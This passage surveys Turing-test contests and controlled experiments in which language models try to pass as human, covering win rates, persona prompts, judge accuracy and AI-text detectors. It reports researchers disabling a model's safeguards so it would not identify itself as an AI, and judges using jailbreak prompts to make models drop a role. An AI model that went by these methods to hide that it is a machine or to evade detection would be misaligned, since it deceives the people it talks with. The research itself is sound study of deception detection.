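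The 2008 contest at the University of Reading cut sessions from more than twenty minutes per pair to five. Discover's *Computers Take the Turing Test for Artificial Intelligence, But Fall Short* reported that Kevin Warwick, who organised the contest, said afterwards that the machines were now "fooling some of the people some of the time". In 2010, when sessions lasted 25 minutes, only one judge was fooled. An insider wrote on the technology site Slashdot that programs had no chance over that length of time, and gave two other reasons for caution about the 2010 result. The judges all came from engineering and computer science departments, so they might well have known what to expect from a chatbot, and the hidden humans were students who hadn't really understood that their job was simply to be human.

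The contest was last held as a Turing test in 2018. In 2019, visitors to an exhibition in Swansea chatted with seventeen programs that they knew to be programs and voted for their favourites. The contest has not been held since, and nobody ever won the $100,000 prize.

### Eugene Goostman

Eugene Goostman, one of the programs that lost in 2008, fooled one judge out of twelve. Three programmers began work on it in St Petersburg in 2001. Its character is a 13-year-old boy from Odesa who has a pet guinea pig and whose father is a gynaecologist. Vladimir Veselov, one of the three programmers, said they chose the age so that the boy could plausibly know some things and not others. Writing in a foreign language also gives the boy an excuse for bad grammar.

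In June 2012, at an event for the centenary of Turing's birth, 29% of judges took Goostman for a human after five-minute conversations. On 7 June 2014, Warwick ran another contest at the Royal Society in London. Thirty judges each questioned five programs while also talking to a human, and 33% of the judges took Goostman for a human. Warwick announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time.

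The 30% mark behind this claim came from Turing's forecast, not his criterion. It was also low for a three-party test, where the natural baseline is 50%. The margin was very thin. Ten of the thirty judges were fooled, and if two of them had voted the other way, the figure would have been 27%.

Other programs had reached 30% before Goostman. Weintraub's program fooled half of its judges in 1991. At a festival in 2011, a version of the chatbot Cleverbot was judged human in 59% of 1,334 votes, although most of the voters were audience members who had only watched.

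Nobody set the questions or topics of the 2014 conversations in advance, and Warwick's best defence was that this made them unrestricted. But the character of Goostman still limited what judges could learn from the conversations. They could not expect a 13-year-old to know much about most topics, or to explain them well in English, so a wrong or evasive answer proved little.

Youth and limited English don't excuse wrong answers to questions that any 13-year-old could answer in any language. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, put several such questions to Goostman later that month. Asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, the program said it couldn't make a choice right now. It said a camel had "something between 2 and 4" legs, perhaps three, and later gave the same answer about an ant. The shoebox question is very like the breadbasket question that the 1991 referees had ruled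 out. The 2014 judges were free to ask such questions, so the ten who voted for Goostman either didn't ask them or forgave the answers.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objected that once people understand how such a program works, its constant deflection becomes obvious. This seems right, but it applies to experienced judges, and Turing had wanted average ones. Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London raised an objection more relevant to general capability, that the announcement made science-fiction AI seem nearly here when it was not. Nothing suggested that the Goostman program could do anything beyond playing its character.

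### How much weight a contest can bear

Most of these panels were too small for their percentages to mean much. If three of twelve judges are fooled, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 53%, and if ten of thirty are fooled, from about 19% to 51%. The 1996 Loebner contest had only five judges, according to Salon (1997), whose writer was the contest's one human witness. Combining results from different years does not help much, because the topics, session lengths, kind of judge and programs all changed, often at the same time.

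Entrants also adapted their programs to the rules in ways that made them no better at anything a user might want. Hutchens mentions one who made a program type so slowly that a judge could ask only one or two questions, even in a long session. Judges could see each character as it appeared, so several entrants programmed fake typing errors. Seibel noticed that one program made a mistake, backed up, and then typed the correction ten times faster than any human could.

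Shieber thought an annual prize made this unavoidable. He imagined a prize for human-powered flight in 1492, awarded every year to whoever got highest off the ground. The first winner has springs on his shoes. With only a year until the next contest, nobody has time to invent the wing, so everyone builds bigger springs. Shieber contrasted this with a real prize for human-powered flight, which the British engineer Henry Kremer set up in 1959 and a team won in 1977. It had a clear goal just out of reach, and it did not have to be awarded every year.

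The comparison also explains why the contests were poor evidence that AI was weak. After the 1991 event, Epstein said there had been little progress in 25 years. Shieber answered that we would learn nothing from 25 years of springs about the study of birds and anatomy going on elsewhere. Researchers in the field had mostly stayed away from the contest, so there was no reason to expect its results to reflect their work. Anyone who used the Loebner Prize to forecast AI would have been misled in 1991 by the headlines about fooled judges, and later by the long run of failures.

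Because the programs in these contests are known to have been narrow, the results can be used to estimate how often a narrow program passes. In 1991, judges gave human witnesses the verdict "human" in 17 of 20 cases. Weintraub's program got that verdict from five of ten judges. If a generally capable machine would have done as well as the human witnesses, the verdict was only 0.85 / 0.5 = 1.7 times as likely for such a machine as for a program like his. One such verdict should then raise a 10% estimate that a machine is generally capable to about 16%. Using the average of all six programs instead, the ratio is about 6.4 and the estimate rises to about 41%. But that higher figure is right only for a program chosen before the votes came in, so it does not apply to the winner, which is the program the newspapers wrote about.

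## Controlled Turing tests of language models

Since 2023, researchers have run larger experiments with language models. Unlike the Loebner contests, the best of these experiments randomly assign machines to judges and vary one condition at a time.

### Two-party tests in 2023 and 2024

"Human or Not? A Gamified Approach to the Turing Test" describes a 2023 online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a stranger or a language model. Players identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games, but in only 60% of the games against a model. Jones and Bergen ran a two-party test, also in 2023, with five-minute conversations. With its best-performing prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4 was judged to be human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people.

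Most of the other versions did worse. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) report in *The Imitation Game According To Turing* that ELIZA outscored seven of the twelve versions in that experiment. Eight of the twelve were based on GPT-4 and four on the older GPT-3.5.

In their 2024 test, Jones and Bergen prompted GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to adopt the same persona, a terse young person who used slang, made occasional spelling mistakes and didn't take the game very seriously. Temtsin and colleagues point out that this persona closely resembles the chatbot Eugene Goostman. GPT-4 passed 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50% and ELIZA 22%, while real people passed 67% of the time. GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5 at reasoning, but with the same prompt its pass rate was only four percentage points higher.

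### The San Diego experiments

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) moved to the harder format, in which the judge can compare the machine directly with a person. They released their first results in March 2025 and published the full study in May 2026.

The main part of the study consists of 1,023 games of up to five minutes each. The players were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played four rounds as a judge and four as a human witness. Judges saw their two conversations side by side, and at the end had to pick the human, rate their confidence and give a reason.

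GPT-4.5, from OpenAI, and LLaMa-3.1-405B, from Meta, each played with two prompts. The plain prompt told the model that it was about to take a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. It also included the rules and some recent news. The persona prompt added an instruction to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played with the plain prompt only, and ELIZA was the control bot. Jones and Bergen delayed the machines' messages according to their length, so that instant replies would not give them away.

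The table shows how often judges picked each machine as the human.

| Machine | Prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Plain | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Plain | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Plain | 17% | 25% | 21% |

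Judges usually spotted ELIZA, so they were not just guessing.

The result for GPT-4.5 with a persona is very strong, because judges in both groups chose it as the human over real people far more often than chance would explain. The claim that judges could not tell LLaMa from a person is weaker, at least for the undergraduates. They chose LLaMa as the human in 49 of 108 games, and its true win rate with them could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 55%.

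A win rate so far above 50% means that judges noticed differences between GPT-4.5 and people, but took them as signs that the model was the human. Jones and Bergen accept that, in one sense, the model failed to be indistinguishable from people. But they argue that some people also seem more human than others, and that a model could be better than most people at seeming human, just as it could be better at writing poetry. They add that the human witnesses might have done equally well if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

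### What the persona prompt changed

Each judge talked with a randomly chosen machine from each of four groups, in random order. The persona prompt is therefore the most likely reason GPT-4.5 won 73% of the time with it and 36% without it. The prompt made the model twice as likely to win but no better at mathematics, programming or anything else outside the game. It raised LLaMa's win rate by 18 percentage points.

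With the plain prompt, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it could do many things that ELIZA could not. In an earlier two-party test, with a persona prompt, it had a pass rate of 77%. The two formats are not directly comparable, but the prompt probably explains much of such a large difference.

Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a prompt does not undermine the pass, because every AI system needs some kind of programming or instruction, and developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. This is a good answer if the question is whether a machine can pass for a person. It doesn't help anyone infer general capability from the result, because the same machine won either 36% or 73% of the time, depending on the prompt.

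With these win rates, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a machine that wins is generally capable. Suppose again that this chance is 10% before the test, and that a narrow machine would win as often as ELIZA. A single win raises the chance to 26% if capable machines win as often as GPT-4.5 with a persona, and to 15% if they win as often as GPT-4.5 with the plain prompt. It lowers the chance to 9% if they win as often as GPT-4o.

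Even 26% is probably too high, because ELIZA is a poor example of the narrow machines that people might now mistake for capable ones. GPT-3.5 is a better example. Its pass rate in the 2024 test was 50%, compared with 54% for GPT-4, and a likelihood ratio of 54/50 would raise the estimate from 10% to less than 11%.

Before the main experiment, Jones and Bergen tried five prompts and seven models, and kept the persona prompt and the two models that did best. Reporting the scores from this trial could have inflated the win rates, because the best of many combinations usually owes some of its score to luck. But they collected new data after choosing, and had registered their hypotheses in advance, so 73% is a fair estimate of the win rate for the model that achieved it, with that prompt. It is much weaker evidence of how a typical model with a typical prompt would do.

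Ben Bergen suggested in UC San Diego's announcement that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what it takes to appear human. He also said they won by making the kinds of mistakes people make rather than by displaying knowledge.

### What the judges asked

The judges could ask anything, but most made small talk. They asked about daily activities or personal details in 61% of games, and about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked the witness whether it was human in 19%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, although Turing's examples included chess and arithmetic.

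Judges also had little time to explore, and they hardly used the freedom that Dennett's argument requires. The median conversation in the five-minute games had eight messages, so a typical judge saw about four replies from each witness, none longer than 300 characters.

Judges did best when they said something strange, such as typing nonsense, or tried a "jailbreak", an instruction meant to make a model drop its role. Few judges tried either. Jones and Bergen caution that these methods may not have caused the better results, since already skilled judges may have been more likely to use them.

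The undergraduates were better judges than the Prolific workers. They asked more questions about logic and mathematics, and they could ask their fellow students about campus life. But they did better with nearly every kind of question, so the choice of questions cannot explain the whole difference. They still picked GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human, over another student, in 69% of games.

### Fifteen minutes instead of five

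To test whether five minutes was too short, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games with 205 Prolific participants. Each game lasted fifteen minutes, and judges could not stop early. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. GPT-5 with the persona prompt won 59% of its games, LLaMa with the same prompt won 56%, and ELIZA won 17%.

The median conversation in the longer games had 22 messages, almost three times as many as in the five-minute games, but judges still could not reliably pick out the person. The difference between GPT-4.5's 76% among Prolific workers and GPT-5's 59% does not isolate the effect of the extra time, because the model changed as well. LLaMa and ELIZA allow a cleaner comparison. Among Prolific workers, LLaMa's win rate with the persona prompt was 65% in the five-minute games and 56% in the longer ones, while ELIZA's was 27% and then 17%. Either drop could be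 chance, but together they suggest that more time helped judges a little, though not enough to reliably tell LLaMa with the persona prompt from a person.

### GPT-4-Turbo in New Zealand

Temtsin and colleagues got almost the opposite result. They ran the man-woman game described earlier, in which judges were right 43% of the time, alongside a game between a person and OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. In the second game, 36 of 37 judges (97%) identified the machine, so the model clearly failed by Turing's criterion.

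Temtsin and colleagues attribute much of the contrast with earlier studies to the time allowed. With no limit, judges facing the machine took 14 minutes on average, and only four of the 74 sessions across both games lasted five minutes or less. They argue that a five-minute limit makes judges feel less need to examine the witnesses further.

Their data cannot confirm this. They found no relation between the length of a game and whether the judge was right, but judges made only one mistake in the machine games, so there was almost no variation in accuracy to explain. Judges also stopped when they felt sure, so easy games would tend to be short.

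The fifteen-minute games in San Diego are stronger evidence against Temtsin and colleagues' explanation. Temtsin and colleagues recommend a limit of 14 to 23 minutes for experimenters who need one and use 50% as the benchmark. The San Diego games fall within that range, yet judges correctly picked the human over GPT-5 only 41% of the time.

The prompt is a more likely explanation. It told GPT-4-Turbo to play a student at the University of Canterbury, where the experiment took place, and to answer "in formal language for up to two sentences". It also told the model to answer questions strictly, seldom ask any of its own, and make frequent grammatical errors. Formal but ungrammatical prose is an odd way for a student to chat, and nearly the opposite of the slangy character that worked in San Diego. The prompt also included an instruction to pause before answering, but a model cannot control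 when its text arrives, so unless the software added a delay, fast replies could also have revealed that it was a machine.

The choice of model probably also mattered. The nearest comparison in San Diego is GPT-4o with the plain prompt, which undergraduates identified as the machine in 45 of 54 games (83%). That is much closer to 97% than the GPT-4.5 results are, and with so few games, part of the remaining difference could be due to chance. GPT-4 passed as human in 54% of two-party games with a slangy persona, so its close relative GPT-4-Turbo might have done much better with another prompt, but none of these experiments included that combination in a three-party test.

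The experiment shows that a fluent language model can fail a three-party test badly when its builders prepare it poorly, but it is not a good measure of what GPT-4-Turbo could do. A forecaster relying on the New Zealand result would have thought language models were far from passing, shortly before other models passed in San Diego. Temtsin and colleagues wrote that they did not dare estimate how long it would take before such programs had any chance of passing.

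### Preset topics and live questions

*Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments using both a restricted and a much freer conversation test. In the restricted test, judges only read transcripts of conversations between two speakers, each a person or a machine. The speakers had exchanged up to 24 messages about one of ten set subjects, such as food, films or sport. The people in these conversations had been told to chat as if they were texting a friend or a stranger, and were not trying to find out whether they were talking to a machine.

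The judges then decided whether each speaker was human. They recognised people 66% of the time and machines 47% of the time, for an average of 57%, where guessing would give 50%. In conversations between two machines, they took Blenderbot, a chatbot made by Meta, for a person 67% of the time, compared with 64% for people talking to other people. Their accuracy also varied by subject, averaging 60% on conversations about technology and 53% on those about music.

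For the freer test, the researchers built a phone app that let a judge question a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo at the same time, about anything. Judges now identified the machine every time.

It is tempting to conclude that free questions raised accuracy from 57% to 100%. Zhang and colleagues list four other or overlapping differences that may have contributed:

- Judges in the live test asked the questions themselves and were trying to expose the machine, while the others read finished conversations between speakers with no such aim.
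- They could raise personal matters or advanced science. The model struggled to express human values and emotions, but handled technical subjects more easily than most people would.
- The model sometimes gave itself away when it refused a personal or unsafe question, by saying that it was an AI program.
- The human witnesses typed on phones, so the length, speed and style of their answers differed from the machine's. Word limits and artificial delays did not fully remove these differences.

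Two further details suggest that typing or length may have mattered a great deal. The app randomly limited conversations to 1, 5, 10 or 20 exchanges, and judges apparently made no mistakes even with just one. Judges also identified everyone correctly when the researchers asked the human witnesses to imitate a machine. This would be expected if timing gave the answer away, because people can change what they say more easily than how fast they type on a phone.

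The researchers' selection of transcripts also affected the results. When two copies of GPT-3 talked to each other, they sometimes repeated themselves or ended the conversation early, and the researchers replaced those conversations. They also left out another model, DialoGPT, because its conversations were not good enough. A judge questioning a live machine would have seen such failures, so the machines looked somewhat better to the judges who read transcripts. Those judges also read only conversations in which nobody asked a hard question.

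Zhang and colleagues later repeated the live test with Llama-3-70B, a Meta model, after disabling its safeguards so that it would not refuse questions or identify itself as an AI. In 188 games, the 28 judges no longer caught the machine every time, so free questioning doesn't guarantee detection. Judges did better with more exchanges, up to the limit of eight. The researchers changed the model and removed its safeguards at the same time, so the result cannot show which change ended the judges' perfect record.

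### A test in Finnish

The San Diego judges and models used English, which makes up much of the text that models learn from. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to do worse in Finnish, especially because everyday spoken Finnish differs considerably from the formal written language. They preregistered this prediction and tested ChatGPT 5.2.

They also changed how the persona was created. They described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt, rather than writing one themselves. The model proposed a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who writes casually, forgets details and sometimes dodges questions. According to this prompt, the aim was to seem like a credible ordinary person rather than to seem intelligent or helpful. The researchers added only a length instruction, which made each of the machine's answers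 about as long as the human's.

In the 36 completed games, 17 judges picked the right witness and 16 picked the wrong one. The researchers counted the other three judges, who said they were uncertain, as undecided. The prediction failed, although the sample was small. Based on the 33 judges who decided, the true rate of correct answers could plausibly be from 35% to 67%.

The games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions on average because each participant was also answering another judge's questions in the same session. A typical fifteen-minute conversation in San Diego contained about eleven replies from each witness, so the number of questions is more useful than the number of minutes for comparing the difficulty of tests.

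Segersven and Henttonen report no control bot, so the overall result alone cannot rule out inattentive judges. The judges' reasons make inattention less likely. On 23 occasions, judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign that a witness was human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times, whereas inattentive judges would have been right about half the time. These judges noticed a real difference in style, but wrongly assumed that a machine could not write that way. In one game, a missing comma and a colloquial verb form persuaded a judge that the model was human.

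The result also complicates Bergen's remark that models may not know what it takes to appear human. ChatGPT 5.2 devised a successful character, but only after researchers asked it for one as a separate task, whereas the San Diego models with the plain prompt had to devise one while playing. Testing whether newer models have improved at this would require giving GPT-4.5 the same request or having the newer model play the game with the plain prompt.

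### Imitating one particular man

In Wellyanto and colleagues' personal imitation game, from November 2026, the judge knows a particular person and must say which of two witnesses is that person. The person was the paper's lead author. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro imitated him using a 2,400-word autobiography, his scores on a personality test, a description of his writing style and an archive of about 434,000 messages he had sent or received. For each reply, a search program found the 50 passages from the archive that best matched the conversation and added them to the prompt.

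The judges were friends who had known him for two to thirteen years, which ought to make them hard to fool, but the rules kept them from asking their best questions. Each ten-minute conversation had to stick to one of three set problems, such as getting a baby elephant down from the roof of a skyscraper, and players could not ask personal questions like what someone had given them for their birthday.

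In one set of games, the machine competed with another friend who was pretending to be the author, and judges chose the machine in 7 of 10. In the other, it competed with the author himself, and judges chose it in 7 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance. The comparison between them is also unreliable, because the author was holding two conversations at once and the judges had already played earlier rounds.

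Nobody told the judges that a machine might be playing, and 14 of the 20 said afterwards that they had not suspected one. They were trying to work out which friend was typing, so, much like the psychiatrists who interviewed PARRY, they had no reason to ask questions that would expose a machine. The games show that a model can copy a man's style well enough to compete with his friends in ten minutes of talk about elephants and runaway trains, though some judges noticed that it overused his emojis and repeated his catchphrases.

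### Which differences come from the design

The machines' win rates range from zero to almost three in four. The table lists the main tests but omits the control bots and the plain-prompt results for LLaMa and GPT-4o.

| Test | Model | Prompt | Time or length | Who chose the topic | How often judges chose the machine or called it human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen's 2024 two-party test | GPT-4 | Slangy young person | 5 minutes | Judge | 54% (real people: 67%) |
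| Jones and Bergen, short games | GPT-4.5 | Slangy young person | 5 minutes | Judge | 73% |
| Jones and Bergen, short games | GPT-4.5 | Plain | 5 minutes | Judge | 36% |
| Jones and Bergen, short games | LLaMa-3.1-405B | Slangy young person | 5 minutes | Judge | 56% |
| Jones and Bergen, long games | GPT-5 | Slangy young person | 15 minutes | Judge | 59% |
| Jones and Bergen, long games | LLaMa-3.1-405B | Slangy young person | 15 minutes | Judge | 56% |
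| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Student using formal language | No limit; mean 14 minutes | Judge | 3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, transcripts | Several | Varied by model | Up to 24 messages | Researchers | 53% (real people: 66%) |
| Zhang and colleagues, live | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Invented life stories | 1 to 20 exchanges | Judge | 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, live | Llama-3-70B | Safeguards disabled | Up to 8 exchanges | Judge | More than 0% |
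| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | Written by the model | No limit; about 5 questions | Judge | 44% (undecided: 8%) |
| Wellyanto and colleagues, against a friend | Gemini 1.5 Pro | One man's messages and life story | 10 minutes | Researchers | 70% |
| Wellyanto and colleagues, against the man | Gemini 1.5 Pro | One man's messages and life story | 10 minutes | Researchers | 35% |

The gap between 36% and 73% for GPT-4.5 is the only large difference here that we can confidently attribute to test design, because the model, judges and time limit were the same and the researchers assigned the prompts at random. The effect of tripling the time is less certain, because the short and long games used different participants, but it looks small for LLaMa.

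These experiments do not show that the lack of a time limit caused the 3% result in New Zealand, because the model, prompt, judges and laboratory also differed from those in San Diego. They also do not show that the choice of topic caused the difference between the results with transcripts and with live questions. Dennett and Shieber gave good reasons to expect that restricting the topic helps narrow machines, and the transcript results fit that expectation, but no experiment gave the same model and prompt to two groups of judges and restricted the topic for only one.

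The models also improved over the period, which probably explains some of the rise in the table from GPT-3.5's 0% to GPT-4.5's 73%. But GPT-4.5 with the plain prompt won less often than GPT-4 passed with a persona a year earlier, though the difference in format makes that comparison rough. Measuring progress this way would require keeping the prompt, judges and format fixed and changing only the model.

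## Experiments on how judges decide

GPT-4.5's win rate in San Diego doubled when the researchers gave it a persona, although the model and the kind of judge stayed the same. A pass therefore depends partly on what judges notice. A judge may fail to tell a machine from a person because the two write alike or because the judge missed the differences, and the win rate would be the same in either case.

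### Nothing to notice, or something missed

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a judge may be unable to tell who wrote a text. In a failure of encoding, the text holds no information about who wrote it, so no judge could beat chance. In a failure of readout, the judge misses information that a better judge would find.

To separate the two, the researchers used the Strange Stories test, which measures how well people understand what others are thinking. Participants read a short story involving, say, a lie or a misunderstanding, and explain why a character acted as they did. People, GPT-4 and GPT-5 answered questions about the same eight stories. The researchers kept only correct answers and paired each AI answer with a human answer about the same story. They then showed 3,824 people one pair each, asking half to pick the human answer and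 half the AI answer. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also acted as judges, each on pairs that included its own answers.

The researchers scored judges with a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

When a judge has to pick the AI answer, saying "first" is a hit if the AI answer came first and a false alarm if it came second. The function z converts each rate into a distance from 50%, measured in standard deviations of a bell curve, so 69% becomes about 0.5 and 31% about −0.5. A judge with a hit rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 31% has a d′ of about 1. A judge who says "first" 69% of the time regardless of the order has a d′ of 0, because favouring one position doesn't show an ability to tell the answers apart. A negative d′ means the judge tends to pick the wrong answer.

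To find out how much the judges could have noticed, the researchers also trained a simple statistical classifier on twelve features of the answers, such as length, punctuation and typing errors.

| Machine answers from | Classifier accuracy | People: d′ when picking the AI answer | People: d′ when picking the human answer | Same GPT model as judge: d′ for AI / human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
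| GPT-4 | 98.3% | 1.36 | 1.10 | 0.79 / −1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 0.77 | 0.27 | 2.09 / 2.01 |

The classifier still recognised GPT-5's answers more than nine times out of ten, so people had trouble with them mostly because they missed cues that were there. Judging from their scores, people were right very roughly 55% to 65% of the time, while GPT-5 as a judge was right perhaps 85% to 90% of the time.

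Part of the reason is that judges relied on an outdated clue. GPT-4 wrote longer answers than people did, and judges who took length as a sign of AI were usually right. GPT-5's answers were about as long as people's, but judges still treated length as a clue. They made little use of two better clues, GPT-5's denser punctuation and its lack of typing errors.

The wording of the question also mattered. People did clearly better when asked to pick the AI answer from a pair than when asked to pick the human one, even though identifying one also identifies the other. Three-party tests normally ask judges to pick the human.

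These texts were short answers to story questions, not conversations, and the judges couldn't ask anything. Nobody had told the models to write like people, so a persona prompt might have removed some of the clues. The experiment also provides little evidence about ability, because every answer was correct and the best clues for identifying GPT-5 were punctuation and typing errors. Even a judge who identified GPT-5 every time would have learned nothing about how well it reasons.

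### Reading instead of questioning

Dennett and Shieber both assumed that the judge asks good questions. In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025) measured how much it helps judges to ask the questions themselves. They took transcripts of 616 two-party conversations in which students had questioned another student, ELIZA or GPT-4o for up to five minutes. Fifty more students from the same population each read 50 transcripts and gave their own verdicts. The researchers call this a displaced test because the judge takes no part in the conversation.

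The students who had asked the questions were right 64% of the time, and the readers 60%, a difference that could easily be chance. In an earlier version of the experiment, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, reported a much larger gap, with 65% for questioners and 49% for readers. But they had recruited the questioners through social media, while the readers were psychology students. Since the gap nearly disappeared once both groups came from the same population, it was probably due more to differences between the two groups of judges than to the questioning itself.

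This shows that the first judges gained little from choosing the questions themselves. Questions may still be useful, because the readers saw the answers to every question the first judge had asked. The first judges may not have known which questions would expose a machine. The San Diego judges, who mostly made small talk, fit that explanation. Rathi, Bergen and Jones also consider that current models may be good enough to withstand most questioning. Giving some judges better questions could help to decide between these explanations, but their experiment did not do this.

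The readers judged one version of GPT-4o to be human 84% of the time, compared with 73% for the real people. It had been prompted to write informally and make spelling mistakes. When prompted only to persuade the judge that it was human, the same model passed 30% of the time. The readers recognised ELIZA as a machine in 88% of cases, so they weren't calling everyone human.

### AI models as judges

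In 1996, Stuart Watt proposed an inverted Turing test, in which a machine replaces the judge. He wanted to know whether the machine would attribute minds to others as people do, including making the same mistakes. Researchers now also use the format to test whether AI models can detect other AI models.

GPT-4o was bad at telling human witnesses from AI ones. When Rathi, Bergen and Jones gave it the transcripts that the students had read, it was right 49% of the time. It judged 81% of all witnesses to be human, and it judged the informal version of itself to be human in 95% of cases.

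Newer models do much better. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges the transcripts of 557 of the longer three-party games from San Diego. They also tested GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector that relies largely on how predictable the words are.

| Judge | All games | Machine without a persona | Machine with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 89% | Similar in both cases | Similar in both cases |
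| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| The original human judges | 55% | 69% | 40% |

GPTZero's 89% result shows that the machines' messages did differ from people's, so the San Diego judges lost many games because they missed differences that were there. The persona misled people and sharply reduced the accuracy of the language models, but it left enough statistical traces for GPTZero to detect.

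Hager and colleagues point out that the best AI judges were released after the witnesses they judged, and may have been trained on text by those witnesses. These judges might do worse against models of their own generation. Older models did poorly as judges, with GPT-4 right in 48% of games and GPT-3.5 in 40%.

A detector can be good at identifying machines but poor at judging their ability. ELIZA was by far the weakest machine, yet GPTZero identified it as a machine in only 59% of its games, because ELIZA's stock phrases don't resemble the output of a language model. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified it every time.

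AI judges also give misleading reasons. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5's explanations linked analytical, readable and detailed answers to AI, but its choices followed the opposite rule. People's explanations matched their choices better. Experimenters therefore have to analyse GPT-5's verdicts to find out what influenced its choices, rather than rely on its explanations.

Results for speech are similar. In *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), people listened to short recorded conversations, and none of the nine AI voice systems tested passed as human. The listeners were right 73% of the time, while nine general-purpose AI models acting as judges averaged 45%. A model trained for the task reached 96%, so the recordings contained many clues that the other AI judges missed.

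### What people hear about a system beforehand

Prior beliefs can influence judges even more when they are asked whether a system is intelligent than when they are asked whether it is human. The best way to measure the effect of these beliefs is to give people the same system and change only its description.

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, ran an experiment with 162 people and six models from the GPT and Claude families. Before starting, each person saw a page introducing the model with its name and scores for reasoning and creativity. A third saw an accurate page. The rest saw a page about a stronger or weaker model from the same family, so someone about to use GPT-3.5 might read about GPT-5.

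In one experiment, people rated a model's intelligence out of 7 before using it. The average rating was 5.46 among those who expected a stronger model than the one they got, 5.33 among those given an accurate description, and 4.79 among those who expected a weaker model. Everyone then used the model to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. Afterwards, the groups' ratings were closer together but still differed.

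The researchers could not oversell the best models or undersell the worst, so the people with inflated expectations used weaker models on average. If final ratings had followed ability, this group's ratings would have been lower than the other group's, which makes the remaining gap more surprising.

The quality of the finished work depended on which model people had used, and the description had no detectable effect on it. Quality also didn't predict how people's opinions of the model changed. Whether the model had met their expectations and whether they had become more confident in working with it were better predictors. The finding that quality didn't predict opinion is less certain, because GPT-5 graded the work and agreed only weakly with human raters, who agreed just as weakly with one another. With such noisy grades, the study could have missed a modest link.

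An earlier experiment changed what people believed about a chatbot's motives instead of its ability. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* describes the 2023 study, in which Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 310 people talk to a mental-health chatbot for about half an hour. The researchers told one group that the chatbot cared about its users, a second that it was manipulative, and a third that it had no motives. In the first group, 88% believed what they were told, compared with 44% in the second. The first group also rated the chatbot's mental-health advice higher.

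Belief alone may not explain those marks, because the conversations also changed. People who thought the chatbot cared wrote more warmly, and it replied more warmly. Half the participants talked to GPT-3 and half to ELIZA, and Scientific American reported that this feedback occurred only with GPT-3. So people who expected a better conversation with GPT-3 helped create one. A judge in a Turing test could do the same, for instance by asking easier questions of a witness they already trust.

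What people are told about AI can affect how they judge it, even without a conversation. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, showed people a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. They then asked people to rate how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than the others, and a second study nine months later found the same. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, told people that an AI was helping them with word puzzles when there was no AI. These people expected to do better, and still believed they had benefited after they finished.

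Labels can also lower a machine's ratings. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, people rated answers from ChatGPT and from physicians, with labels that were sometimes false. They rated ChatGPT's answers as more empathetic under either label, but they also gave higher empathy ratings to any answer labeled as a physician's. ChatGPT's answers with a physician's label got the highest ratings. The design separates the effect of the text from the effect of raters' beliefs about who wrote it, and both effects were large.

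AI judges respond to labels as well, although studies disagree about how much:

- *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports that Gemini's preference for a text rose from 11% to 51% when a false label named Claude as its author.
- *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also found that changing the label on identical material changed the scores.
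- *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that naming the true authors of medical answers reduced eight AI judges' preference for their own answers by only about 8%.

The difference may come from whether the labels were true. A model may already favour answers in its own style, so a correct label would add little, while a false one would conflict with the style. Removing names is therefore sensible, but the judge may still favour its own style.

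### Whether experience helps

If judges miss real clues, people who know AI well should miss fewer of them. The strongest evidence that they do is in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors* (2025). Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer paid people to read articles of under 1,000 words and say whether a person or an AI had written each one.

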